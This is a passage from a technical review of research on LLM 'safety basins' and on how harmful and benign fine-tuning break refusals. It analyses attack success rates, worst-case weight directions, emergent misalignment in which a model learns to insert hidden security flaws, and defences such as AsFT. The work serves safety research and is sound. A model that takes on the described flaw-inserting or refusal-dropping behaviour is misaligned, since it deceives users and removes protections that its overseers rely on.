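In a second run, Peng and colleagues trained for ten epochs on the same 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, which Bianchi and colleagues had created for safety training. The Llama model ended with an ASR of 0.2%, or one request in 520, the same as before fine-tuning. After the same training, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 ended at 1.3%, below its starting value.

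On their two-dimensional landscape of the Llama models, harmful fine-tuning quickly moved the model out of the basin, while the mixed run kept it inside. They conclude that a model stays safe as long as fine-tuning keeps it within the basin.

That conclusion is close to true by definition, because the basin is the region where the ASR is low. A fine-tuned model with an ASR of 0.2% must be in a low part of the landscape, whatever kept it there. The simplest explanation is that the safe examples trained the model to keep refusing, a behavior that harmful fine-tuning normally destroys.

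Unlike the two ASR figures, the plot shows that the mixed model lies in the same low-ASR region as the original, with no ridge of unsafe models between them. This is useful to anyone who wants to blend the two models. But the plot doesn't show that the basin protected the model, or that the basin's size before training would have predicted the outcome.

Besides including safe data, the mixed run had twice as many examples and twice as many epochs as the other run, so it processed four times as many examples in total. The preserved safety is more impressive because the model saw each harmful example ten times instead of five, but the difference also means that the two endpoints come after unequal amounts of training.

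### Searching for the worst direction

Fine-tuning follows a direction that suits its data. Chen and colleagues also searched directly for the direction that does the most damage. They write the problem as

δ = arg max L(θ + αδ), subject to ‖δ‖² = E[‖N(0, I)‖²]

L is the benchmark loss, which is high when the model performs badly, and "arg max" means the δ that makes L as large as possible. The condition on the right fixes the length of δ, since otherwise the search could increase the loss just by moving the weights further. That length is √n, the same as for random noise (N(0, I) in the formula), so worst-case and random directions move the weights equally far at the same α.

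In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the Mistral model, moving the weights along these directions raised the loss to its maximum at the smallest step plotted. This happened for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety, so all the curves coincide.

This is strong evidence that a model can have a wide basin along random directions and still collapse very rapidly along another direction. The search doesn't have to find the worst direction to show this, because one bad direction is enough. Chen and colleagues compare the result with adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network gets wrong after changes so slight that a person may not notice them. With inputs too, a few carefully chosen small changes do great damage although most do nothing.

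The plots can't show how far the weights can move before the drop begins, because the drop is already complete at the first point. In the raw scores for random noise, the points are 0.0005 apart. If the worst-case plots use the same spacing, their first step moves a seven-billion-weight model by 0.0005 × 83,666 ≈ 42. This is more than ten times the 3.14 that one Alpaca fine-tuning run moved Qwen2.5-7B, so the plots would skip every distance that run covered. Testing much smaller values of α would show where the drop begins and allow a comparison between models, which is impossible when every curve looks the same.

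### Three fine-tuning directions for one model

Chen and colleagues expected fine-tuning to fall somewhere between random noise and the worst case. They plotted three directions for Qwen2.5-7B:

- **Benign fine-tuning.** This direction leads to Qwen2.5-7B-1M, the official version for very long texts. The training data is supposed to resemble the original data.
- **Normal fine-tuning.** This direction comes from one epoch on Alpaca, whose data differs more from the original. Most other researchers would call this benign, because the examples contain nothing harmful.
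- **Adversarial fine-tuning.** This direction comes from ten training steps on harmful data from AdvBench.

The benign direction gave a landscape like that of random noise, with a basin followed by a loss of ability. The Alpaca direction gave a narrower and sharper landscape. Along the adversarial direction, safety collapsed quickly, but performance in mathematics, coding and general knowledge changed much as it does under random noise. The model had learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is", which is enough to replace the opening of a refusal.

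These plots are easy to misread because the fine-tuned models are not at α = 1. Chen and colleagues stretch these directions, too, to the length of random noise:

δ = √n · (θ_sft − θ₀) / ‖θ_sft − θ₀‖

Here θ₀ is the original model and θ_sft the fine-tuned one. The real fine-tuned model is therefore at

α = ‖θ_sft − θ₀‖ / √n

For the Alpaca run that moved the weights by 3.14, α is 3.14 / 83,666, or about 0.00004. The points on the curve are 0.0005 apart, so the first point after the origin is about 13 times as far from the original model as the fine-tuned model is. At α = 0.007, where the published raw scores for random noise end, the model would have moved almost 190 times as far. Most of the curve therefore describes models moved much further in the Alpaca direction than the fine-tuning moved them. The long-context model moved much further than the Alpaca model and falls within this range,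 but the ten adversarial steps moved the weights even less than the Alpaca run did.

Chen and colleagues stretched the directions so that they could compare sensitivity at equal lengths. But a narrower basin in the Alpaca plot doesn't mean that the Alpaca model left the basin, and a collapse in the adversarial plot doesn't show how unsafe the model was after ten steps. Peng and colleagues put the fine-tuned model at α = 1, so their plots show how safe that model is, but they make it harder to compare runs of different lengths. Marking the real model's position on a stretched plot, and testing a few points on the way to it, would show how safe the model is and still allow comparison at equal lengths.

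In the adversarial experiment, AdvBench supplied both the harmful training data and the safety test. Unless the two sets were separate, some of the collapse in safety could reflect training on the test requests. The model probably still became more compliant with harmful requests in general, because harmful fine-tuning had that effect in Qi and colleagues' earlier experiments, even on requests outside the training data.

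Chen and colleagues claim that adversarial fine-tuning follows "nearly worst-case directions". Their worst-case directions destroy every ability, while their adversarial direction destroys refusals and leaves the other abilities largely intact, so the claim can only be right for safety. Even there, a steep curve along each direction doesn't prove that the directions are similar, since there may be many different ways to break a refusal. Measuring the angle between the adversarial direction and the worst-case direction for safety would be a more direct test.

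### Secure and insecure code

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior to behave badly in unrelated situations. Chen and colleagues describe the original experiment, by Betley and colleagues (2025), in which an aligned model learned to insert security flaws into code without telling the user. The model also gave anti-human answers and dangerous advice in response to questions unrelated to code.

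The same experiment had a control model, which was trained on the same prompts with secure answers and stayed aligned. Chen and colleagues used both datasets to compute two directions for Qwen2.5-7B. Each was a gradient, the direction in weight space that improves the model's fit to the data fastest from the starting point. They moved the model along each direction and tested its refusals on AdvBench and its general knowledge on MMLU.

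On AdvBench, the basin was much narrower along the insecure-code direction than along the secure-code direction, but on MMLU the two basins were similarly wide. The insecure-code and secure-code datasets used the same prompts, so the difference in safety must come from the answers and not from training on code in general. The MMLU result makes it unlikely that the insecure-code direction just does more damage to the model overall.

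They present this as an explanation of emergent misalignment, in which the model leaves the safety basin while staying in the capability basin. This fits the phenomenon, but it doesn't explain why training on data about code should move the model towards a loss of refusals. The test also measures something narrower than emergent misalignment. AdvBench contains openly harmful requests, whereas the surprising part of the original result was the model's hostile answers to ordinary questions. Asking the perturbed models those ordinary questions would be a better test.

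A gradient also gives only the initial direction of training. The direction can change as the model learns, so the overall direction from the original model to a fully trained insecure-code model could be quite different. Plotting that direction too would show whether the initial gradient is a good guide. Computing the gradient doesn't require a fine-tuned model, so if it reliably pointed towards the eventual damage, a developer could use it to check a dataset before training on it.

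### AsFT and the alignment direction

If some directions preserve safety and others don't, a trainer could try to keep fine-tuning in the safer ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, propose a way to do this. They define an alignment direction as the difference between the weights of an aligned model and its unaligned version:

d_aligned = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the alignment direction runs along the line from the pretrained model to the chat model, where the work on safety basins began. The researchers also fine-tuned the chat model on 10 to 500 examples from each of four harmful datasets and recorded the direction in which the weights moved each time, d_harm = θ_harm − θ_aligned. These harmful directions were nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.00063.

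Yang and colleagues then measured how far they could move three models in each direction before the models became unsafe.

| Model | Furthest safe move along the alignment direction | Furthest safe move along a harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call the resulting shape a "narrow safety basin", long in one direction and thin in the other. Since a trainer doesn't know in advance which direction will be harmful, they treat everything orthogonal to the alignment direction as suspect. Their method, AsFT, adds a penalty to the training loss:

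Loss = L_task + λ‖C_⊥ΔW‖²

L_task is the ordinary loss for the new task, and ΔW is the change in the weights. C_⊥ removes the part of the change that lies along the alignment direction, so the penalty applies only to the rest. λ sets the strength of the penalty and is normally 1.

The main experiments used LoRA to fine-tune models on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. A classifier then judged the models' answers to new harmful requests, and the harmful score is the percentage of answers it judged unsafe. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on four tasks. Safe LoRA, an earlier method, also uses the alignment direction, but corrects the weights after training instead of during it.

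| Task | Harmful score: ordinary fine-tuning | Safe LoRA | AsFT | Task score: ordinary fine-tuning | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | 48.0% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 94.5% | 93.3% |
| AGNEWS (news topics) | 17.6% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 56.0% | 36.0% | 14.4% | 23.8% | 26.0% |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 20.4% | 5.2% | 3.2% | 49.8% | 58.9% |

AsFT reduced the harmful score substantially on every task, with little or no loss in task performance. On the news task, it also reduced the harmful scores of other models, from 73.6% to 15.2% for Llama-3-8B and from 49.2% to 5.2% for Qwen-2-7B. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the average harmful score fell from about 22% to 5%, and training took 7.5% longer. AsFT protected less well as the share of harmful training data rose. When that share was 30% to 60%, the average harmful score was 19.7%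 with AsFT, compared with 63.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

The mathematics results conflict and need checking. The main comparison gives a task score of 23.8% without the penalty and 26.0% with it, but a separate test of λ values gives 26.0% without it and 23.8% at λ = 1. The harmful score at λ = 1 is also 3.2% in that test, compared with 14.4% in the main comparison. AsFT appears protective in both cases, but it is unclear whether it helps or slightly hurts the model's mathematics.

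Adding safety examples to the training data doesn't reliably keep a model as safe as it was in the two runs by Peng and colleagues. Yang and colleagues included SafeInstr in their comparison, a method that adds such examples and comes from the same research by Bianchi and colleagues. It lowered the harmful score from 48.0% to 9.2% on sentiment and from 56.0% to 17.6% on mathematics, but only from 17.6% to 16.8% on news topics.

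### Are orthogonal directions harmful?

AsFT's good results don't establish the claim behind it, that directions orthogonal to the alignment direction are harmful. Yang and colleagues showed that harmful directions are nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction, but so is almost every other direction in a space with billions of dimensions.

Random directions are a counterexample to the claim that moves orthogonal to the alignment direction are generally dangerous. In the paper's own measurements, a random direction has a cosine of about 0.0085 with the alignment direction, which is an angle of 89.5°, so less than 0.01% of a random move's squared length lies along the alignment direction. If the claim were true, random noise would destroy refusals almost as quickly as harmful fine-tuning does. But Llama-2-7b-Chat has a safety basin along random directions that is visible on curves whose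 points are 0.05 apart. That spacing is about five times the distance of 0.0099 at which harmful directions become unsafe.

This comparison assumes that both papers use the same units. Yang and colleagues write in their main text that they scale every direction to length 1, but they describe their plots as using layer-wise scaling, as Peng and colleagues do. Layer-wise scaling is more plausible. It would mean that the Llama model tolerates a move of about 13% of its weights' length along the alignment direction and 1% along a harmful one. An absolute length of 0.0099, spread over seven billion weights, would hardly change any of them.

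The lengths in the first table come from the alignment direction and from directions produced by harmful training, not from a general sample of orthogonal directions. Yang and colleagues mention sampling 20 directions for their plots, but the table has no row for random directions. Adding one would show whether the alignment direction is unusually safe or harmful directions are unusually dangerous. The existence of random basins suggests that much of the difference comes from harmful directions being unusually dangerous.

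They also estimate the effective rank of each change, roughly the number of independent directions in which it alters a weight matrix. For harmful fine-tuning, it averaged 179 out of a maximum of about 4,000. This also suggests that harmful changes occupy a small part of the orthogonal space, and that most of that space could be harmless.

Yang and colleagues reply to part of this objection by pointing out that harmful directions have an even smaller cosine with the alignment direction than random ones do, 0.0006 against 0.0085. But the random value is suspiciously large, since it should be about 0.00001 in seven billion dimensions. A value of 0.0085 is typical of only about 8,800 dimensions, so they may have averaged the cosines of many short pieces of the weights. Until the calculation is clear, the gap between the two values is little evidence about safety. In any case, the two cosines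 correspond to angles of 89.96° and 89.5°, and a difference that small couldn't explain why moving the weights in a harmful direction does damage and moving them in a random one doesn't.

The alignment direction is also safe only within a limited distance, because moving backwards along it for its full length turns the chat model into the pretrained one. The published measure takes the largest safe distance in either direction, so the safe distance backwards could be much shorter than the reported one.

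There is a simpler explanation for AsFT's success. If nearly all of an update is orthogonal to the alignment direction, a penalty on the orthogonal part is nearly a penalty on the whole update, and the method mainly keeps the model close to its starting point. The way Yang and colleagues compute the penalty makes this more likely. They work on one weight matrix at a time and, to save computation, approximate the projection onto the alignment direction as

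Ĉ_aligned = d_aligned d_alignedᵀ / ‖d_aligned‖

Halving every entry of d_aligned halves this quantity without changing the direction. If the aligned and unaligned weights differ only slightly, Ĉ_aligned is close to zero, so C_⊥ removes almost nothing. The penalty is then close to λ‖ΔW‖², so it depends on how far the weights move but hardly at all on the direction they move in.

Their ablation, which penalized movement along the alignment direction instead, doesn't rule this out. The harmful score stayed high at every penalty strength, and they take this as evidence that the choice of direction matters. But such a penalty leaves almost the whole update free, so it would probably have had little effect with any direction. A variant of AsFT that estimates the harmful direction from data and penalizes movement along it reduced the average harmful score on the news task from 14.8% to 9.0%, while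 standard AsFT reduced it to 3.2%. If movement along the harmful direction were the whole problem, one might expect the variant to do about as well as standard AsFT, though an inaccurate estimate of that direction could also explain the gap.

Two more training runs would help settle the question. One would replace the alignment direction with a random direction scaled to the same size, and the other would use a plain penalty on ‖ΔW‖². If both protected the model as well as AsFT does, the alignment direction would have no special role in the defence.

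## Why random directions miss the damage fine-tuning does

If a model's refusals depend strongly on a few directions in weight space and hardly at all on the rest, they can survive a large random change to the weights but fail after a small change from fine-tuning. A random change is spread across all seven billion dimensions, so almost none of it falls along those few directions. Every test that uses random directions has this limit, no matter how many it tries.

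### A table of curvatures

ASR doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so working out the limit requires a measure of safety that does. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) treat refusal as a skill with its own set of prompts and ideal answers, and score a model by the average logarithm of the probability it gives those answers. The loss from changing the weights is the drop in this score.

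They assume that the aligned model already gives every answer its ideal probability. The loss then equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the aligned model and the changed one, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero at the aligned model and never negative, so the aligned model sits at the bottom of a bowl. For a small change Δθ, the height of the bowl is

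loss ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, a table of curvatures with one row and one column for each weight. For each answer sampled from the model, one computes how fast the answer's log-probability changes with each weight. Multiplying every pair of these rates gives a table, and F is the average of such tables over many prompts and answers. For a model with seven billion weights, F would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers estimate only parts of it.

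In a model with two weights, F might have 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The loss is then ½(100a² + 0.01b²), where a and b are the changes in the two weights. Changing the first weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while the same change in the second raises it by 0.00005.

The sharp directions of a real model usually mix many weights. They are eigenvectors of F, perpendicular directions whose effects add up. The curvature along each one is its eigenvalue, λ, and all n eigenvalues sum to the trace of F, Tr(F).

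### The cost of a random move

A move of length η along the sharpest direction costs ½η²λ_max. For a random move, consider how its length divides among the n eigenvectors. If the move has length 1, the squares of its n components add up to 1. Since a random direction favours none of the eigenvectors, each square is 1/n on average. The average cost of a random move of length η is therefore

η² Tr(F) / (2n)

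which depends on the average curvature, Tr(F)/n, and not on the highest.

Suppose a model has seven billion weights and 100 sharp directions, each with curvature λ, and its loss is flat in all the others. The trace of the Hessian is then 100λ, so a random move raises the loss, on average, by one 70-millionth as much as a move of the same length along a sharp direction. Because the increase grows with the square of the length, a random move has to be √70,000,000, or about 8,400, times as long to do equal damage.

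The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of sharp directions. Its last column gives the length of a move along a sharp direction that would do the same damage as a random move of length 251, the size of the safety basin that Chen and colleagues give for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Equally sharp directions | How many times as long a random move must be | Sharp move equivalent to a random move of 251 |
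|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83,666 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 8,367 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 837 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 84 | 3 |

These are rough magnitudes, since the quadratic formula may not hold as far out as 251.

Sampling more random directions doesn't help. If a model has n weights and 100 sharp directions, about 100/n of a random move's squared length falls along the sharp directions, and this tiny share typically varies by only 14% from one random direction to the next. All random directions should therefore give similar curves, which fits the nearly identical ones Chen and colleagues found. So agreement between random curves is no evidence that harmful directions are absent.

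### How far fine-tuning moves a model

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues list the distance from the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B to several related models.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench, learning rate 0.000001 | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 |
| To the pretrained version | 25.98 |
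| To the version for very long texts | 152.06 |
| Random noise with σ = 0.003 | 250.99 |
| To the mathematics version | 1,820.83 |

(The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights.)

Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, which they say confirms their claim that benign fine-tuning within the basin preserves a model's abilities. But the appendix lists only distances, not tests of whether the fine-tuned models are still safe. The pretrained version is also an awkward case for their claim. It lies only a tenth of the way to the edge of the supposed basin, yet by their own account pretrained models can't hold a conversation or take any of the benchmarks, which is why they left them out of their experiments.

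Chen and colleagues report that safety collapsed in a ten-step AdvBench run, but they don't give the run's distance or learning rate, and their stretched curve for it probably skips distances as short as 0.071. The run may or may not be the one in the table, so it doesn't prove that a move of 0.071 can destroy a model's safety. Putting 80 harmful requests to the saved model would show whether so short a move is enough.

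Guo and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested the same chat model after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, when its ASR was 63.6%. They don't report how far the weights moved, but we can estimate it from their settings. They made five passes through the 100 examples in batches of 20, which is 25 steps, at a learning rate of 0.00005. Adam, the usual optimizer for this kind of training, typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. If they used Adam, a typical weight moved by at most about 0.00125, and the whole model by at most about 0.00125 × 83,666 ≈ 105. The unsafe model would then have moved a distance less than half of 251.

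If the basin includes every model within a distance of 251, the claim that models inside it stay safe is therefore very probably false. Random tests show that nearly all models at that distance refuse, but training can produce one that doesn't.

Benign fine-tuning can do more damage than noise that moves the weights equally far, contrary to what Chen and colleagues expect. They reason that people fine-tune a model on benign data to improve it, so this should harm existing abilities less than random noise does, making the damage from noise an upper limit. In their own experiment with a small GPT-2 model of 127 million weights, the loss on web text started at 3.05. If the units in their table are right, noise of length 169 raised it to 3.29, while fine-tuning on mathematics raised it to 5.14 after a move of only 1.7. Noise had to be about 180 times as long as the fine-tuning move to do the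 same damage. The experiment measured general language ability, not refusal, but the Fisher calculation predicts this kind of gap.

### What the smoothing guarantee covers

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from any fine-tuning, including the harmful kind. They use randomized smoothing, a method that other researchers developed to protect models against maliciously altered inputs. Instead of answering with the weights θ, the smoothed model adds Gaussian noise ε to them and answers with θ + ε. Let p be the average safety score of noisy copies of the original model, and D the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. The average score of noisy copies of the fine-tuned model is then at least

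Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. In the main example, σ is 0.003 and p is 0.9, which makes Φ⁻¹(p) 1.28. For a move of 0.003, D/σ is 1 and the guaranteed score is Φ(0.28) ≈ 0.61. For a move of 0.01, D/σ is 3.33 and the guaranteed score is Φ(−2.05) ≈ 0.02.

Chen and colleagues put the size of the guaranteed region at 0.01, although the guarantee there allows 98% of answers to be unsafe. Even the AdvBench run moved the weights seven times that far. They acknowledge that common fine-tuning lies outside the region, and explain that the guarantee has to cover the worst possible direction. If the larger noise level in their appendix, σ = 0.03, were correct, the guaranteed score would be 0.14 for the AdvBench run but still practically zero for both Alpaca runs.

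Noise of length 251 yields a guarantee for distances of only about 0.003 because the noise is spread over seven billion directions. Along any single direction, including the line from the original model to the fine-tuned one, its typical size is just σ. The noisy copies of the two models form two clouds of the same shape. If their centres are σ apart, the clouds overlap heavily, so a region of safe models that contains most of one cloud must also contain much of the other. At a distance of 0.071, the centres are almost 24σ apart and the clouds barely overlap, so one can be safe whether or not the other is.

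No proof that uses only the average score can give a tighter bound. Suppose a flat boundary separates safe models from unsafe ones, and the original model is on the safe side, 1.28σ from the boundary. Then 90% of its noisy copies are safe. If fine-tuning moves the model straight towards the boundary, its score falls by the full amount the formula allows.

A wider basin would extend the guarantee in proportion. But to guarantee even a score of 0.5 after the longer Alpaca run, the original model would have to keep its average score of 0.9 at σ = 2.45, more than 800 times the measured noise level. The guarantee also applies only to noisy copies, so it doesn't cover a model that someone fine-tunes and then runs without noise.

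### How benign training could reach the sharp directions

Training on harmful examples directly rewards compliance, so its gradient probably has a large component along the sharp directions for refusal. Springer and colleagues show that in this case the distance moved along those directions grows in proportion to training time t, and the safety loss grows as t². They argue that mathematics problems and everyday instructions, whose effect on safety is less obvious, also cause damage because the path of fine-tuning bends.

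A model with two weights shows the idea. Suppose that x has no effect on refusals and y affects them with curvature λ. Both weights start at 0, and the fine-tuning loss is

L = −x − kxy

At the start, the direction of steepest descent is entirely along x, so the training looks harmless. But the slope in the y direction is proportional to x and therefore grows as training increases x. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about kt²/2. The safety loss, ½λy², is then λk²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. A defence that removed the harmful part of only the first gradient would change nothing, because that gradient has no y component.

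For a full model, Springer and colleagues write the path as

θ(t) − θ = −tg + (t²/2)∇g g + …

Here g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and ∇g is the table of that loss's curvatures. The product ∇g g describes how the path bends. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The d sharpest directions for a skill such as refusal each have a curvature of at least λ, and the curvatures of all the other directions add up to no more than a small number ε.
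2. **Initial orthogonality.** The part of g that lies along the sharp directions has a length of at most ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The part of ∇g g that lies along the sharp directions has a size of at least γ, after weighting by their curvature.

If all three hold, the same weighted distance moved along the sharp directions is at least γt²/2, minus a term proportional to εt and another of order t³. Halving the square of the main term gives a safety loss of γ²t⁴/8. Springer and colleagues call this fourth-power growth the quartic law and offer it to explain why safety seems to fail suddenly.

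### What the proof assumes

Springer and colleagues call the damage "structurally inevitable" under these conditions. That is too strong for the general case, because the curvature-coupling condition already assumes that the path bends towards the sharp directions. If ∇g g were unrelated to refusals, almost none of it would lie along those directions, for the same reason that random noise misses them. The theory doesn't explain why the curvature of a mathematics loss should be coupled to refusals. Springer and colleagues also didn't measure γ for any model, because the calculation takes too much computing power.

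The proof also has a gap. It replaces the safety loss with a quadratic approximation, which leaves an error of order t³. The effect that the proof is supposed to establish is of order t⁴. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴ (100 times as large at t = 0.01), so the error could cancel the effect.

A different argument can repair part of this. The safety loss is never negative, whether one follows the path forwards or backwards in time. If it has no t² term, it can't have a t³ term either, because that term would make the loss negative on one side of zero. The lowest-order term it can have is then t⁴. But other t⁴ terms can add to γ²t⁴/8 or cancel it, so γ alone doesn't determine the damage. And if the gradient has even a small component along the sharp directions, the loss does have a t² term, which dominates at the very beginning of training.

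Other assumptions matter less or are easier to check. One is that the model gives every ideal answer its ideal probability. Released models don't, but Springer and colleagues show that the quadratic formula only needs to be a lower bound on the loss near the model, up to an error of order t³. Another is that training descends the loss continuously. Real fine-tuning takes separate steps, sometimes only a few dozen, and a large step may not follow the smooth path.

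Experiments by Springer and colleagues support low-rank sensitivity. For Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they estimated F from 100 safe answers, one weight matrix at a time, and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Some of this concentration is automatic, because an F built from 100 gradients has at most 100 eigenvalues above zero in any model. The steep decline within those 100 is more informative. They also tested a score based on F against the harm from several datasets, but they didn't test the quartic law. One way to test it would be to save checkpoints during one benign run and plot the KL divergence on refusals against training time, to see whether it grows more like t² or t⁴.

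Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched the gradient of harmful training, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 least similar ones. The attack success rate reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. With another selection method, it reached 66.7%. Reducing the initial overlap with harmful training helped, but most of the damage remained. We would expect this if the fine-tuning path bends, although the selected examples may also have had some overlap from the start.

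### Safety routing

Guo and colleagues argue that a pretrained model already represents harmful content internally, and that alignment mainly trains the late layers to route these representations to a refusal. In their account, benign fine-tuning disturbs this routing but leaves most of the representations intact.

They looked for this in the Fisher matrix, again one block of weights at a time. After fine-tuning a Llama model on 100 Alpaca examples, the highest curvature for refusals rose by a factor of 11.2 in the output matrix of the last feed-forward block. For science questions, it rose by a factor of only 1.2. In the middle layers, the curvature for refusals fell.

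The rise in curvature could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. Guo and colleagues estimated F from the gradients of fixed refusal answers, which are small when a model already gives those answers with high probability. A model that has stopped refusing will have larger gradients, so the measured curvature will go up. The same effect could explain why they found that extra safety training lowered the highest curvature by a factor of about 100 across most layers, because the refusals they used for the measurement came from that training set.

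That reduction is hard to reconcile with the view that sharp curvature alone makes safety fragile. By the quadratic formula, lowering the curvature by a factor of 100 should let the weights move ten times as far for the same loss. Yet the version with about 10,000 extra safety examples still lost most of its refusals in the benign fine-tuning. The fine-tuning may have moved the weights far enough to cancel the improvement, or the measured flatness may hold only near the starting point.

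Guo and colleagues also copied internal activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one while both processed the same harmful request. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the original lead of refusal words over compliant ones. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because copying that state is almost the same as copying the answer. The state already contains the combined output of every layer, and only a normalization and the conversion to token scores come after it.

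Their recovery experiment is more convincing. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on just 10 safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% in both the Llama and Qwen models. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Beginning each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also restored some of the lost safety, without any training. This lowered the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000. Two or three words can hardly teach a model which requests are harmful, so the fine-tuned models must have kept much of that knowledge.

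The recovery also fits the idea that a few directions control refusal. Guo and colleagues report using batches of 8, five passes and a learning rate of 0.00001 for the recovery, which makes ten steps for 10 examples. By the earlier estimate for Adam, a typical weight could move by at most about 0.0001, less than a tenth of the limit for the benign fine-tuning. The recovered model therefore probably didn't return to its starting point, and a short move in the right direction seems to have been enough to restore refusal.

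An ASR of 0% doesn't show that the recovered models can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, since a few refusal examples might teach a model to refuse too much. Guo and colleagues checked general ability with multiple-choice and yes/no benchmarks, which are poor at detecting excessive refusal. Sending the recovered models harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a better check.

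### The dispute over a safety subspace

The idea that safety occupies a small part of weight space goes back at least to a 2024 pruning experiment by Boyi Wei and colleagues. According to Springer and colleagues, removing a specific 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety but left its other abilities intact, while removing a random 3% had hardly any effect.

This result cannot explain the gap between random noise and fine-tuning on its own. In a seven-billion-weight model, 3% is 210 million weights. If the loss curved equally sharply along all of those and were flat along the rest, a random move would need to be only about six times as long as one confined to those weights to do equal damage. The basin of 251 is 80 times as long as the move made by the longer Alpaca run. Pruning is also a large change, because it sets weights to zero. If the removed weights are of typical size, the model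 moves by about 17% of the length of its whole weight vector. The experiment therefore shows which weights refusals rely on, but not how sharply the loss curves near the original model.

A small safety subspace may also overlap with the directions that other abilities depend on. Guo and colleagues found that the sharpest directions accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions, so both abilities depend heavily on a few directions. They didn't report whether these were the same directions. Kaustubh Ponkshe and colleagues titled a 2025 workshop paper *Safety Subspaces Are Not Distinct*, although Guo and colleagues cite it among studies that place safety in a low-dimensional subspace.

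The other evidence on whether a model can lose its refusals without losing its general abilities is mixed. The pruning result suggests that it can, as does the harmful direction along which Qwen2.5-7B lost its refusals but kept its other abilities. Benign fine-tuning was less selective. The 100 Alpaca examples that broke the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. The Qwen model's score fell less, from 74.3% to 69.7%. A direct test would be to find the sharpest directions for refusals, move the weights along those alone, and measure refusals and general knowledge at each step.

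Some defences block movement along the directions on which refusals depend. If other abilities rely on the same directions, this would also make new tasks harder to learn. Even if the directions are separate, Springer and colleagues argue that a defence has to keep recalculating the ones it blocks during training, because they can rotate as the weights change.

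## How well the scores predict fine-tuning damage

A random probe almost entirely misses the directions along which fine-tuning breaks refusals, but it could still help predict the damage. If safety training that makes a model more resistant to noise also makes it more resistant to fine-tuning, the two kinds of resistance would be correlated across models, and the one that is easier to measure would help predict the other. Researchers have tested whether this happens by comparing two models with different scores, comparing the effects of different datasets, and deliberately widening a model's basin before fine-tuning it.

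### Llama against Vicuna

Peng and colleagues based VISAGE's predictive claim on a test of two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. They fine-tuned each on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, then gave every fine-tuned model all 520 AdvBench requests. Llama's VISAGE score is 85.32. For Vicuna they used 73.26, the lower of the two scores they published for it, but Vicuna ranks second with either score.

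| Harmful examples | Llama-2-7b-Chat, ASR | Vicuna-7B-v1.5, ASR | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.5% | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.2% | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The standard error comes from the usual formula for two proportions,

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/520 + p₂(1 − p₂)/520)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two attack success rates written as fractions. By convention, a gap of about two standard errors is the least that counts as evidence of a real difference. The gap after 10 examples falls just short of that, the gap after 50 exceeds it, and the gap after 100 is well below it. In plain counts, Vicuna failed to refuse 21, 20 and 7 more requests than Llama did. Both models received the same requests, so comparing them request by request would be more precise, but that requires the individual answers.

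This error covers only the choice of requests and leaves out random variation in training, which may well be larger. Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point spread between random seeds for a smaller Llama model, more than twice the widest gap in the table. Their model and test were different, so the figure doesn't carry over exactly, but it shows why one run per model is not enough to interpret a gap of four points.

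Even if the gaps are real, they partly reflect the models' different ASRs before fine-tuning. After 10 examples, Llama's ASR had risen by 85.0 points and Vicuna's by 86.7. After 100 examples, Llama's had risen by 95.2 points and Vicuna's by 94.2, so by this measure fine-tuning damaged Llama slightly more.

The ASR before fine-tuning also ranks the two models correctly, and measuring it takes 520 answers instead of VISAGE's 4,800. The comparison therefore can't show that measuring the landscape adds anything to an ordinary safety test. It also can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the system prompt, because each model kept its own default prompt during training and testing, and only Llama's gives detailed safety instructions.

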